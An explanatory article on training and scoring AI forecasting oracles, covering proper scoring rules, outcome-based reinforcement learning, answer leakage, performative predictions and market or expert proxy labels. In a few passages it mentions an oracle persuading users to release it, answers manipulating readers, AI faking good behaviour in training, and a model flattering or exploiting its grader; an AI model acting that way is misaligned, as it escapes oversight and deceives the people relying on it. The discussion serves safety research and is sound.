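# How to reward an oracle AI when the true answer comes late, depends on its answer, or never comes

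## What an oracle is, how its answers are scored, and when the truth is missing

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. People read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early paper on the idea, concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Much of the remaining danger comes from the answers, because they can influence the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could write at least one message that would get its users to let it out.

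*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent version of the design. A network estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of evidence, and has no stake in which of its predictions come true. Separate code, which people can inspect, takes any actions.

Training an oracle, whatever its design, requires scoring each answer. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer immediately, as when it runs tests on a program. But many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle have answers that can't be checked this way, because they concern the distant future, events that the answer itself may influence, or policies that nobody adopted.

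### From a question to a training signal

A forecasting question needs a way to be settled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as an event, a criterion for deciding whether the event happened, and a date for applying the criterion. The forecaster sees only information from before the forecast and states a probability. A question's resolution is the moment its true answer becomes fixed and the rule that fixes it. "Will inflation be high next spring?" has no resolution, because two reasonable people could look at the same spring and disagree. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that does have one, which asks whether the US consumer price index would show a year-over-year rise of at least 4.0% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report. The figure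 the bureau publishes settles the question.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, uses the resolved answer to change a language model (a network that produces text piece by piece, with some randomness). Turtel and colleagues had their model answer each question eight times. In each attempt, the model reasoned and then gave a probability, which a formula scored against the real outcome to produce a reward. The training program subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each one, then adjusted the network's internal weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. A training run consists of thousands of such adjustments. If there were four attempts instead, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happened, a reward equal to minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome would give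 −0.49, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01. Subtracting the average of −0.21 would leave −0.28, −0.04, +0.12 and +0.20, so the update would favour the 0.9 forecast most.

An episode is the period over which training adds up reward and adjusts the system to increase it. In the example just given, an episode seems to be a single question, from reading it to receiving the score. But the unit a developer calls an episode may not match the period over which training pushes the system to increase reward. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, separates this "intuitive" episode from the "incentivized" one, which extends only as far as the consequences that can causally affect the updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens after 1 July can affect any update, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and could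 be far shorter. The definition covers only how far ahead training directly pushes the model to look, so a trained model may still have aims that reach further. Episode length matters for an oracle because delaying the reward until a distant outcome is known can extend the episode to include whatever the answer causes in the meantime.

### Why an honest probability scores best

Two formulas do most of the scoring in this field. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Then:

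Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Both scores are losses, so lower is better, and a developer who wants a reward flips the sign. Some authors define the scores with the sign already flipped. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and a forecaster who knows this considers reporting 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0. The expected loss is the average of the losses in each outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome. For a report of 0.9, the expected Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

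| Report | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it does not | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite |

Exaggeration pays when the event happens, and costs more than it gained when the event does not. A little algebra shows that this holds in general. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier loss of reporting p is

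q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no choice of report lowers it. Even an honest and perfectly informed forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, the figure in a worked example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The absolute gap between p and y, left unsquared, is not a proper score. In the example, its expected loss falls from 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 to 0.34 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.0, so it rewards forecasters for claiming certainty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel,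 2025) credits Brier, in 1950, as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

The Brier loss is at most 1, but the logarithmic loss grows without limit as a forecaster nears certainty in the wrong answer. One such answer could outweigh all the others in training, so Turtel and colleagues clipped every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the logarithmic loss at about 6.9.

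A proper scoring rule favours the honest answer on average, but training scores each question against a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die. The right probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, the update favours an attempt that said 100%. Similarly, 0.9 scored best among the four attempts described earlier. If the true chance there was 0.7, though, the event fails to happen three times in ten, and then the 0.9 attempt does worst. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average push is −0.10 for the 0.3 attempt, +0.06 for 0.7, and +0.02 for each of the other two. The honest answer gets the largest push on average, but this kind of training needs a great many resolved questions for that average to outweigh the luck of single outcomes.

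This arithmetic assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Every row of the table uses the same true chance, 0.7, whatever the forecaster reports. If announcing 0.9 would itself raise the chance to 0.85, the rows would no longer describe the same event and the comparison would fail. John McCarthy listed this among his assumptions when he gave the modern definition of properness in 1956. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work since then has assumed the same thing, usually without stating it.

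### Three ways for the truth to go missing

Sometimes the truth comes late. Suppose a coastal city wants to know how likely it is that the sea, as measured by a named tide gauge, will be at least 30 centimetres higher in 2060 than in 2020. The question is well posed, since it has a rule and a date for settling it, and the city's forecast will hardly affect the sea. But a developer will have no outcome to compare the forecast with until 2060, when the model that made it will be long obsolete. The wait would also yield only one outcome, whereas Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 resolved questions, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) regard it as infeasible to get the true answers to long-range questions in time to evaluate a forecaster, and the questions in their long-horizon test set resolve by 2028.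 Ordinary training therefore leaves out the 2060 question. The model will still answer it if asked, but no reward has ever corrected an answer of that kind.

In other cases the truth depends on the answer. Whether a named bank will fail this quarter is a question that resolves within three months, so waiting is no great burden. The difficulty starts when a newspaper prints the oracle's forecast and depositors read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with a toy version in which publishing a probability p makes the real chance of a bank run

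p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the oracle prints 30%, the real chance drops to about 25%, and if it prints 75%, the real chance rises to about 77%. A forecast of exactly 10%, 60% or 90% matches the real chance. The oracle could therefore print either 10% or 90% and be accurate, with the same expected Brier loss of 0.09, although the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other. Sometimes no accurate answer exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half, which prevents the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing, and the outbreak happens. Every number the forecaster could give is then wrong. A supervisor who rescued the bank only when the printed forecast passed 50% could create the same problem.

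Ordinary training goes wrong here in one of two ways. A developer can train on past bank failures, from years when no depositor was reading the oracle. Those labels are sound, but they record how banks fare without a published forecast, so the oracle's answers will be inaccurate once people act on them. Or the developer can train on live, published forecasts, but then the reward depends partly on how the answer affected the bank, which McCarthy's assumption rules out. Keeping forecasts secret doesn't help much because, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes, people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence what they do.

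The true answer to some questions never comes. One example is whether a carbon tax would have cut US emissions more than the subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. The act contained about $370 billion of clean energy spending, mostly tax credits, and no carbon price, according to *Comparing U.S. Emission-Reduction Policies and Electricity Prices*, a note from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. Anyone can look up emissions under the subsidies, but nobody can observe what they would have been under the tax, because it wasn't adopted. Economists use models to study such questions. Clausing, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) used one to estimate that adding a modest carbon fee to the act would significantly increase its emission cuts. Their estimate is for a fee added to the subsidies, not a tax replacing them, and it could be wrong. An oracle rewarded for matching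 it would learn to reproduce the model, including any mistakes in it.

Asking before the decision only partly helps. In early 2022, an oracle could have given two conditional forecasts of emissions, one if Congress chose the tax and one if it chose the subsidies. The forecasting site Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, as its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains. Boeken and colleagues call such a pair observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can actually arise, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the ones that cannot. Once Congress had settled on subsidies, the oracle's score would have been the same whatever it had said about the tax, so training would not have corrected the tax forecast, which Congress needed in order to tell whether it was making a mistake.

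On a small scale, an experiment can supply the missing truth. For an oracle that picks the most promising research project from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and another project drawn at random, so that the two can be compared. But a country cannot run two national climate policies over the same decade. The three difficulties can also occur together. A conditional forecast of how a carbon tax would affect the sea level in 2060 cannot be checked until then and may never be testable. If legislators believe the forecast, it may also influence which policy they adopt, and therefore which policy's effects can be observed.

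### Five views on what to reward

Researchers have proposed five broad answers to the question of what an oracle's reward should track.

- Score the oracle on real outcomes and nothing else, as Turtel and colleagues do, and count on the skill it gains to carry over to questions that have not resolved.
- Let other forecasters stand in for the missing answer, whether through a market price (Levy trained small models on prices from the prediction market Polymarket), an expert panel's estimate or a comparison among several forecasters.
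- Reward coherence, the agreement of the oracle's probabilities with one another under the laws of probability, which Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure without any outcomes by working out how much a bettor could be sure of winning against them.
- Have people or other models grade the reasoning as soon as the oracle gives it, much as a company in one example from *Scheming AIs* rewards a system today for actions that look good for profits in the long term.
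- Keep every outcome that the oracle could influence out of its reward, either by paying it only on random occasions when nobody reads the answer, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, or by training it on a fixed body of evidence, as Bengio and colleagues do.

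## Rewarding real outcomes, past and future

An oracle can flatter a human grader or exploit the blind spots of a model that grades it, but it can't alter an inflation figure that doesn't depend on its forecast. This is the main reason to grade oracles only against real outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give two more in *Future-as-Label*. An outcome brings in evidence the forecaster lacked, whereas a model acting as judge re-reads the evidence the forecaster already had. Outcomes also need no human labelling, because they become known with time. Market prices and expert forecasts are also easy to collect, but they are sometimes wrong.

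On this view, the delay before an answer arrives is an engineering problem, and developers have tried two ways around it. They can train the model on questions that have already resolved, while hiding the answers from it, or they can store its forecasts and reward them once the outcomes are known.

### Training on the past

A language model's knowledge stops at the date of the last text its developer trained it on. Whatever happened afterwards is still the future for the model, although the developer can look it up. *Future-as-Label* turns this gap into a training procedure. An example from the later comparison of scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, which follows the same procedure, shows how it runs:

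1. The developer picks a cutoff date, here 15 January 2026, and gathers news articles published up to then. A language model reads them and writes a question about something still open: will the Trump administration end or suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March?
2. The forecaster in training receives the question together with relevant articles, none of them dated after 15 January.
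3. A separate model, which training never changes, reads articles from after the cutoff and decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts. If it can't decide with confidence, the developer throws the question away.
4. The forecaster makes several attempts, and the training program scores them and updates the model in the way described earlier.

Other groups have varied nearly every step. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 written by a language model. The researchers showed the forecasting model each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught it how the events had turned out instead of how to forecast them.

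Yes/no questions have another weakness as training material, because a model with bad reasoning still gets about half of them right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their model, OpenForecaster, mostly on questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. OpenForecaster gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. A separate language model writes each question from an article that reports the event, so the article supplies the answer.

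Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, from March 2026, describes work by the forecasting company Mantic. Mantic's research agents gathered evidence on every question before training began. The model then had to describe several scenarios for when the event would next occur and give each a weight. Software calculated the probability from the resulting curve.

In all of these systems somebody else had chosen the evidence, so training never taught the forecaster what to look for. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that writes its own queries, opens articles and runs calculations before it answers, and the final reward adjusts all of this behaviour together. The model also forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, so several forecasts can be graded against one outcome. It uses a dated archive of 18.8 million news articles from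 *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Model trained | Training questions | Reward | Result on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion parameters | 110,000 yes/no | Brier | Brier score 0.215 before training, 0.190 after (seven answers combined); OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | about 52,000 open-ended, 2,000 yes/no | Accuracy plus Brier | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times larger |
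| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 yes/no | Logarithmic | Brier score 0.247 before, 0.179 after; a model seven times larger scored 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines | 120 billion | about 10,000 yes/no | Brier | 38.6 points before, 45.8 after (higher is better), marginally above the best general models tested |
| Ye and colleagues (AlphaBet) | 106 billion | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier | 0.731 before, 0.626 after; Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 |

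The scores in different rows are not comparable. Mantic's scale gives 0 to a forecaster who always answers 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. The AlphaBet figures use a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over every possible answer, so it can reach 2.

Some models started out forecasting poorly. The untrained model in *Future-as-Label* scored 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most of the dramatic things people ask about don't happen, which any forecaster picks up quickly. The comparison of scoring rules allows a rough check. In its test set, 28.5% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would have scored 0.285 × 0.715, or about 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the model trained on the Brier score scored 0.165. Training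 roughly doubled the model's lead over a forecaster who knew only the base rate. This is a real gain in skill, though a smaller one than a comparison with 0.25 would suggest.

Ye and colleagues tested whether training had made their model better at finding evidence or at judging it. They took the articles the model had found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each collection without searching further. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. Evidence still mattered a great deal in Mantic's results. Without the prepared research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched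 the untrained model that had them.

Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version of AlphaBet trained on one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full version. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The full version had nearly four times as many forecasting tasks to learn from, though both versions got the same number of attempts at each training step.

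### Which reward, and why forecasts run to extremes

The choice among strictly proper scoring rules matters a little in practice, though in theory it shouldn't, because they all reward honesty. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the logarithmic one, perhaps because a single Brier loss can't exceed 1. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with five different rewards. The Brier-trained and log-trained models had almost identical Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653, but the log-trained model was better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier-trained model. The small differences in overall performance shifted when they repeated both runs with different random seeds.

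One proper rule did badly. Nearly all its sensitivity is around 50%, so forecasts of 5% and 15% earn almost the same reward. The model trained on it ended with a calibration error of 0.095, not much below the untrained model's 0.110. A proper rule guarantees that honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward, but the penalty for deviating from them may be too small for a model to learn from.

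Open-ended questions complicate the choice of reward. Chandak and colleagues first rewarded only correct answers. Their model's answers improved, but its stated probabilities became worse than useless because the reward didn't depend on them. They then tried a Brier reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer stated with probability q and −q² for a wrong one. The model learned to answer "Unknown" on about 40% of questions, with a stated probability near zero.

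The arithmetic shows why. If a guess has a true chance c of being right and the model reports q = c, the average reward is

c(2c − c²) − (1 − c)c² = c².

A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average and "Unknown" earns 0, so the reward barely favors guessing. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average reward for a guess with chance c of being right from c² to c + c², or 0.0525 when c is 5%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so stating the true confidence still earns the most on average. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose, and the Brier score got no worse.

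The usual algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards so that easy and hard questions produce updates of similar size. The division is easy to overlook, but for forecasts it can do more damage than the choice of scoring rule, because the rule no longer reliably rewards honest probabilities.

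Suppose an event has a true chance of 90% and the model, asked twice, answers 85% and 95%. Both answers are five points off, so they have the same expected Brier loss and training should favour neither. If the event happens, the 95% answer's reward is 0.01 above the pair's average. If it doesn't, that reward is 0.09 below the average. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so these differences cancel in expectation. But the standard deviation of the two rewards is also 0.01 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so dividing by it turns both differences into 1. The 95% answer is then 1 above average nine times in ten and 1 below average the other time, so training pushes the model towards it.

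Ye and colleagues derived the general rule. For large groups, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the division makes training aim at

q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so that the values for all outcomes add up to 1,

where q(k) is the true chance of outcome k and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. In the example this gives 0.9/0.01 against 0.1/0.09, a target of 98.8%. For a yes/no question with Brier rewards and closely bunched answers, the rule comes down to multiplying odds: the target odds are the true odds times the odds of the model's current forecast. True odds of 9 to 1 and a forecast of 9 to 1 give a target of 81 to 1. Once the forecast has moved up, the target moves further still, and in principle the process stops only near certainty.

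Turtel and colleagues saw this in 2025, when 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. In one forecast, the model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event, after reasoning only that this was very unlikely. In the AlphaBet experiments, the division barely changed accuracy while the probability scores kept getting worse, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. All the later systems in the table omit the division.

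Even without it, the 14-billion-parameter model began in 2025 to mix Chinese into its English reasoning and produce broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for garbled text and missing explanations and allowed a bonus for good explanations, so their final reward did not depend only on outcomes.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, are more pessimistic about single outcomes. They trained a model to state each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it based on the game's result failed because single results were too noisy and the updates corrupted the model's reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions, and excluded the reasoning text from the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model then matched the betting market's calibration.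 This method needs a large record of similar cases, which doesn't exist for a ceasefire between two particular countries.

### Leakage and other flaws of hindsight

Training a model to forecast past events works only if the outcomes stay hidden from it. Leakage of information from after the question date inflates the model's test results, and during training it teaches the model to spot the leak.

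A training question can give away its own answer. Chandak and colleagues generated questions with a program that had the answer in its input, and over 40% of the questions stated that answer outright, despite instructions not to. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Chandak and colleagues had a second model rewrite the passages that gave away the answer, then deleted any question that still contained it. They also removed ambiguous questions and those with numerical answers. They kept 52,000 of about 745,000 candidates. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved the model more than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaks.

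Search can also leak later information. According to Chandak and colleagues, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warned that search engines' date limits are unreliable. Publishers update old articles, and the ranking of results can reflect later events. A search for news from before an election may put the eventual winner at the top because that person is now famous. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites, which nobody can edit afterwards, instead of live search. They also withheld everything published in the last month before a question resolved. The drawback is that the final month often has the most useful news. Turtel and colleagues kept using a search service in 2025, but had another model look for articles that contained later information and dropped the affected questions from the test.

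The choice of questions can leak answers more subtly. If a question created in January asks whether something will happen before December, and it has already resolved when a developer collects questions in June, the answer is almost certainly yes, because it can't resolve to no until the deadline. A model could learn that distant deadlines mean yes. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 test by including only questions due to close by the time they assembled it. *Forecast-Dojo* has a related flaw. It drops events as trivial if the market was already nearly certain of the actual outcome, but keeps those where the market was nearly certain and wrong, so confidence looks riskier in this collection than it is on the real market.

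Dates can also be wrong, because newspapers sometimes report an event weeks after it happened. Earlier articles may then give away the answer to a question that looks open. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web access find the earliest date on which each answer was public. Only 64% of the questions they checked had resolved after the cutoff.

Finally, information from training questions can leak into the test. Turtel and colleagues began their 2025 test period only after the last training question had resolved. Mantic tested on unseen questions from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. A model rewarded on events from late 2025 may learn how things stood after the tournament, which would help it on the tournament questions but not on others. Mantic's gain may still be real, but its result is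 less secure than those from tests that began after training ended.

### Waiting for the answer

The answer to a question about tomorrow can't leak, because nobody has it yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built on this principle. Each day the system collects possible events from 72 websites, turns them into roughly 2,000 yes/no questions and keeps 500, spread across subjects. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day.

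At 8 p.m. the model receives the questions, all due to resolve the next day. It must search the web at least once, and it makes four attempts at each question. Ordinary training software needs a reward immediately, so Han and colleagues modified theirs to store the searches, reasoning and forecast with the reward left blank. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards with negative Brier scores, and replays the stored attempts to update the model.

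Han and colleagues ran this loop for eight days on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the same 500 new questions to all nine saved versions of each model on a single day, so that no version had easier questions or fresher news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from the first version to the last. The models also improved on formats not included in the training, such as multiple choice and numerical forecasts.

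Even with a delay of one day, the system couldn't find an outcome for 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time over five days of observation, because a website was late or someone had postponed or cancelled the event. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which leaves about 320 of the 500. If postponed events always drop out, training also never penalizes the model for failing to foresee a postponement. Live questions allow another shortcut, since the model may look up a prediction market during its search and copy the price. Han and colleagues did not block such sites.

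Now suppose the questions take ten years to resolve instead of one day. The delay would slow the model's learning. The daily loop can update a model about 3,650 times in ten years, with each update building on the last. If the ten-year loop waited for each batch to resolve before issuing the next, it would make one update per decade. If it instead issued a new batch every day, a loop begun in December 2026 would make no updates until December 2036. After that it would make one a day, each correcting forecasts that a model had made ten years earlier. Storage would not be an obstacle, since 500 questions a day for a decade comes to about 1.8 million questions and 7.3 million attempts.

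The late update would improve the 2026 model, but nobody would be using that model by then. Turtel and colleagues chose o1 as their example of a leading model in 2025, and by October 2026 Ye and colleagues were using GPT-5.6 for comparison. If the update were applied instead to a 2036 model that reasons quite differently, it would adjust the probability of sentences that model would never have written.

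The developer could instead train the 2036 model from scratch on the stored questions, treating them as past questions. But that model's training text would cover the intervening decade and include many of the answers. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value in this way as models trained on later text appear. To avoid this, someone in 2036 would have to build a modern model using only text from before 2027.

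The same limit applies to training on the past, where a question's horizon can be no longer than the time since the model's knowledge ended. The model behind AlphaBet came out in July 2025 and the paper followed in October 2026, so the model could have trained on horizons of about fifteen months at most. The ten-year answers have to rely on skill learned from shorter questions, which may not carry over.

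### How good AI forecasters are now

On ordinary tournament questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. On questions taken from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

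The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people as they forecast in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on those questions, and of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, human and AI, none had clearly beaten the price. A high rank there may partly reflect leaving the market price unchanged.

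Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the frozen baseline because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but considers it unknown how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts.

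Markets still forecast better than most models that aren't given market prices. The 14-billion-parameter model of 2025 scored 0.190, while Polymarket's prices scored 0.151 (lower is better). In *Forecast-Dojo*, the best of twelve models scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498. A forecaster can score worse than a market overall and still have information that the market's prices don't reflect. In a simulation, the 2025 model bet one share on every question, betting on yes when its forecast was above the market price and on no when it was below. It made a profit of $52 on $433 staked, nearly all of it from questions the market had priced between 40% and 60%.

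Little of the progress against humans is clearly due to outcome training. Mantic outscored most professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with general-purpose models that it hadn't trained for forecasting, and the institute describes Cassi's system as an elaborate arrangement of searches and combined models. The case for rewarding outcomes rests on the before-and-after comparisons and one other result from Mantic. When Mantic looked for the best combination of five answers from any mix of models, two came from the model it had trained on outcomes. That model was only slightly more accurate than the others, but it made different mistakes.

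## Using crowd, market and expert forecasts as labels

A developer can use outcomes to train an oracle only on questions that have resolved or soon will. But informed people already have opinions on many other questions. Traders set prices on elections two years away, and a developer could ask a panel of oceanographers how likely the sea at a city's tide gauge is to rise 30 centimetres by 2060. The developer can use the price or the panel's estimate as a proxy label, a stand-in for the true answer, and score the oracle's forecast against it the same day.

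Such labels may help even on questions that resolve quickly, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. If an event has a 30% chance, a well-informed crowd might put it at 27% or 36%, which is much closer to the right answer than an outcome label of 0 or 1. But when the crowd's members all make the same mistake, asking more of them doesn't remove it.

### The price now, the price later and the outcome

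*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three labels for the same forecast. The example question, asked in December 2023, is whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. In the paper's model, an initial test takes place in February and the outcome follows in March. The developer could score the December forecast against the December market price, the February market price, or the outcome. Lee and colleagues call the true chance of success, given what anyone could know in December, the "hidden probability". Nobody can observe it, so each label is only an estimate.

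Suppose the hidden probability is 0.3. An outcome's average squared distance from it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the expected Brier loss even for an honest forecast. Suppose also that prices on questions like this are 0.05 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A price's average squared distance from 0.3 is then 0.05² + 0.08² = 0.0089, less than a twentieth of the outcome's.

A model learns from many questions, though, and if it trains on N similar ones its answer will settle near the average of their labels. Averaging shrinks the luck in the outcomes and the scatter in the prices, but leaves the bias that the prices share:

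error from outcomes = 0.21/N

error from prices = 0.05² + 0.08²/N

The two are equal when N = (0.21 − 0.0064)/0.0025, or about 81.4, so outcomes are the better labels when there are 82 or more similar questions. The last column of the table shows a label halfway between the price and the outcome, assuming that the market's errors are independent of the chance variation in the outcome.

| Similar questions | Squared error from outcomes | From prices | From a half-and-half blend |
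|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0089 | 0.0547 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0031 | 0.0060 |
| 82 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |

Near the crossover, the blend has half the error of either label alone. For a question about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, a developer can collect a thousand similar cases. But US presidential elections come once every four years, and Lee and colleagues recommend relying on market prices for such rare events.

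The February price can be a better label than either the December price or the outcome. Suppose the test has an even chance of passing, and the mission has a 10% chance of success after a failed test and a 50% chance after a passed one, which again makes the hidden probability 0.3. The traders are too hopeful. They give the test a 75% chance of passing and put both of the later chances two percentage points too high, so the December price is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.42. By February everyone knows the test result, so the traders' mistake about the test no longer matters. The price is now 0.12 or 0.52, which averages 0.32 over many similar cases. If the prices have no random scatter, the December price is the best label when there are one or two similar questions, the February price when there are three to about 425, and the outcome when there are more. Lee and colleagues found the same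 pattern in simulations, though they did not train a model on the three labels.

Real prices become more accurate over time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two prices, taken ten days apart, for each of 3,175 resolved questions on ForecastBench. The later prices had a lower (better) Brier score, 0.0767 against 0.0843.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that a later price close to 0 or 1 could be used in place of the outcome when a question is still open. A developer who kept only questions with such prices would bring back the leak described earlier, because most questions that look settled long before their deadline resolve yes.

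### Turning forecasts into rewards

The simplest method is imitation, which rewards the model for answering close to the market price. Levy did this with the 512 Polymarket questions that had the highest trading volume. The model read a short news summary for each question and gave a probability, and the training program scored that probability against the market price at the time of the summary.

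Halawi, Zhang and colleagues combined crowd forecasts with outcomes in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They generated 16 candidate forecasts per question, each with its reasoning, and kept those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. Training on all of these could have made the model overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to get the training target. If the crowd's forecast was 60% and the event happened, a forecast of 70% became a target of 65%, and a forecast of 80% was discarded. The outcome determined whether the target was above or below the crowd's forecast, but the two never differed by more than 7.5 points.

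Another option is to keep the outcome as the reward and subtract a penalty when the model strays from the market. Lee and colleagues propose measuring the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and weakening the penalty for markets with few participants. The effect is easier to see with a squared gap. If q is the hidden probability, m the price and λ the weight of the penalty, the model does best on average by reporting

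(q + λm)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a hidden probability of 0.3 and a price of 0.35, the best report is 0.325. An equal blend of price and outcome would lead to the same report, so the penalty and the blend have the same effect.

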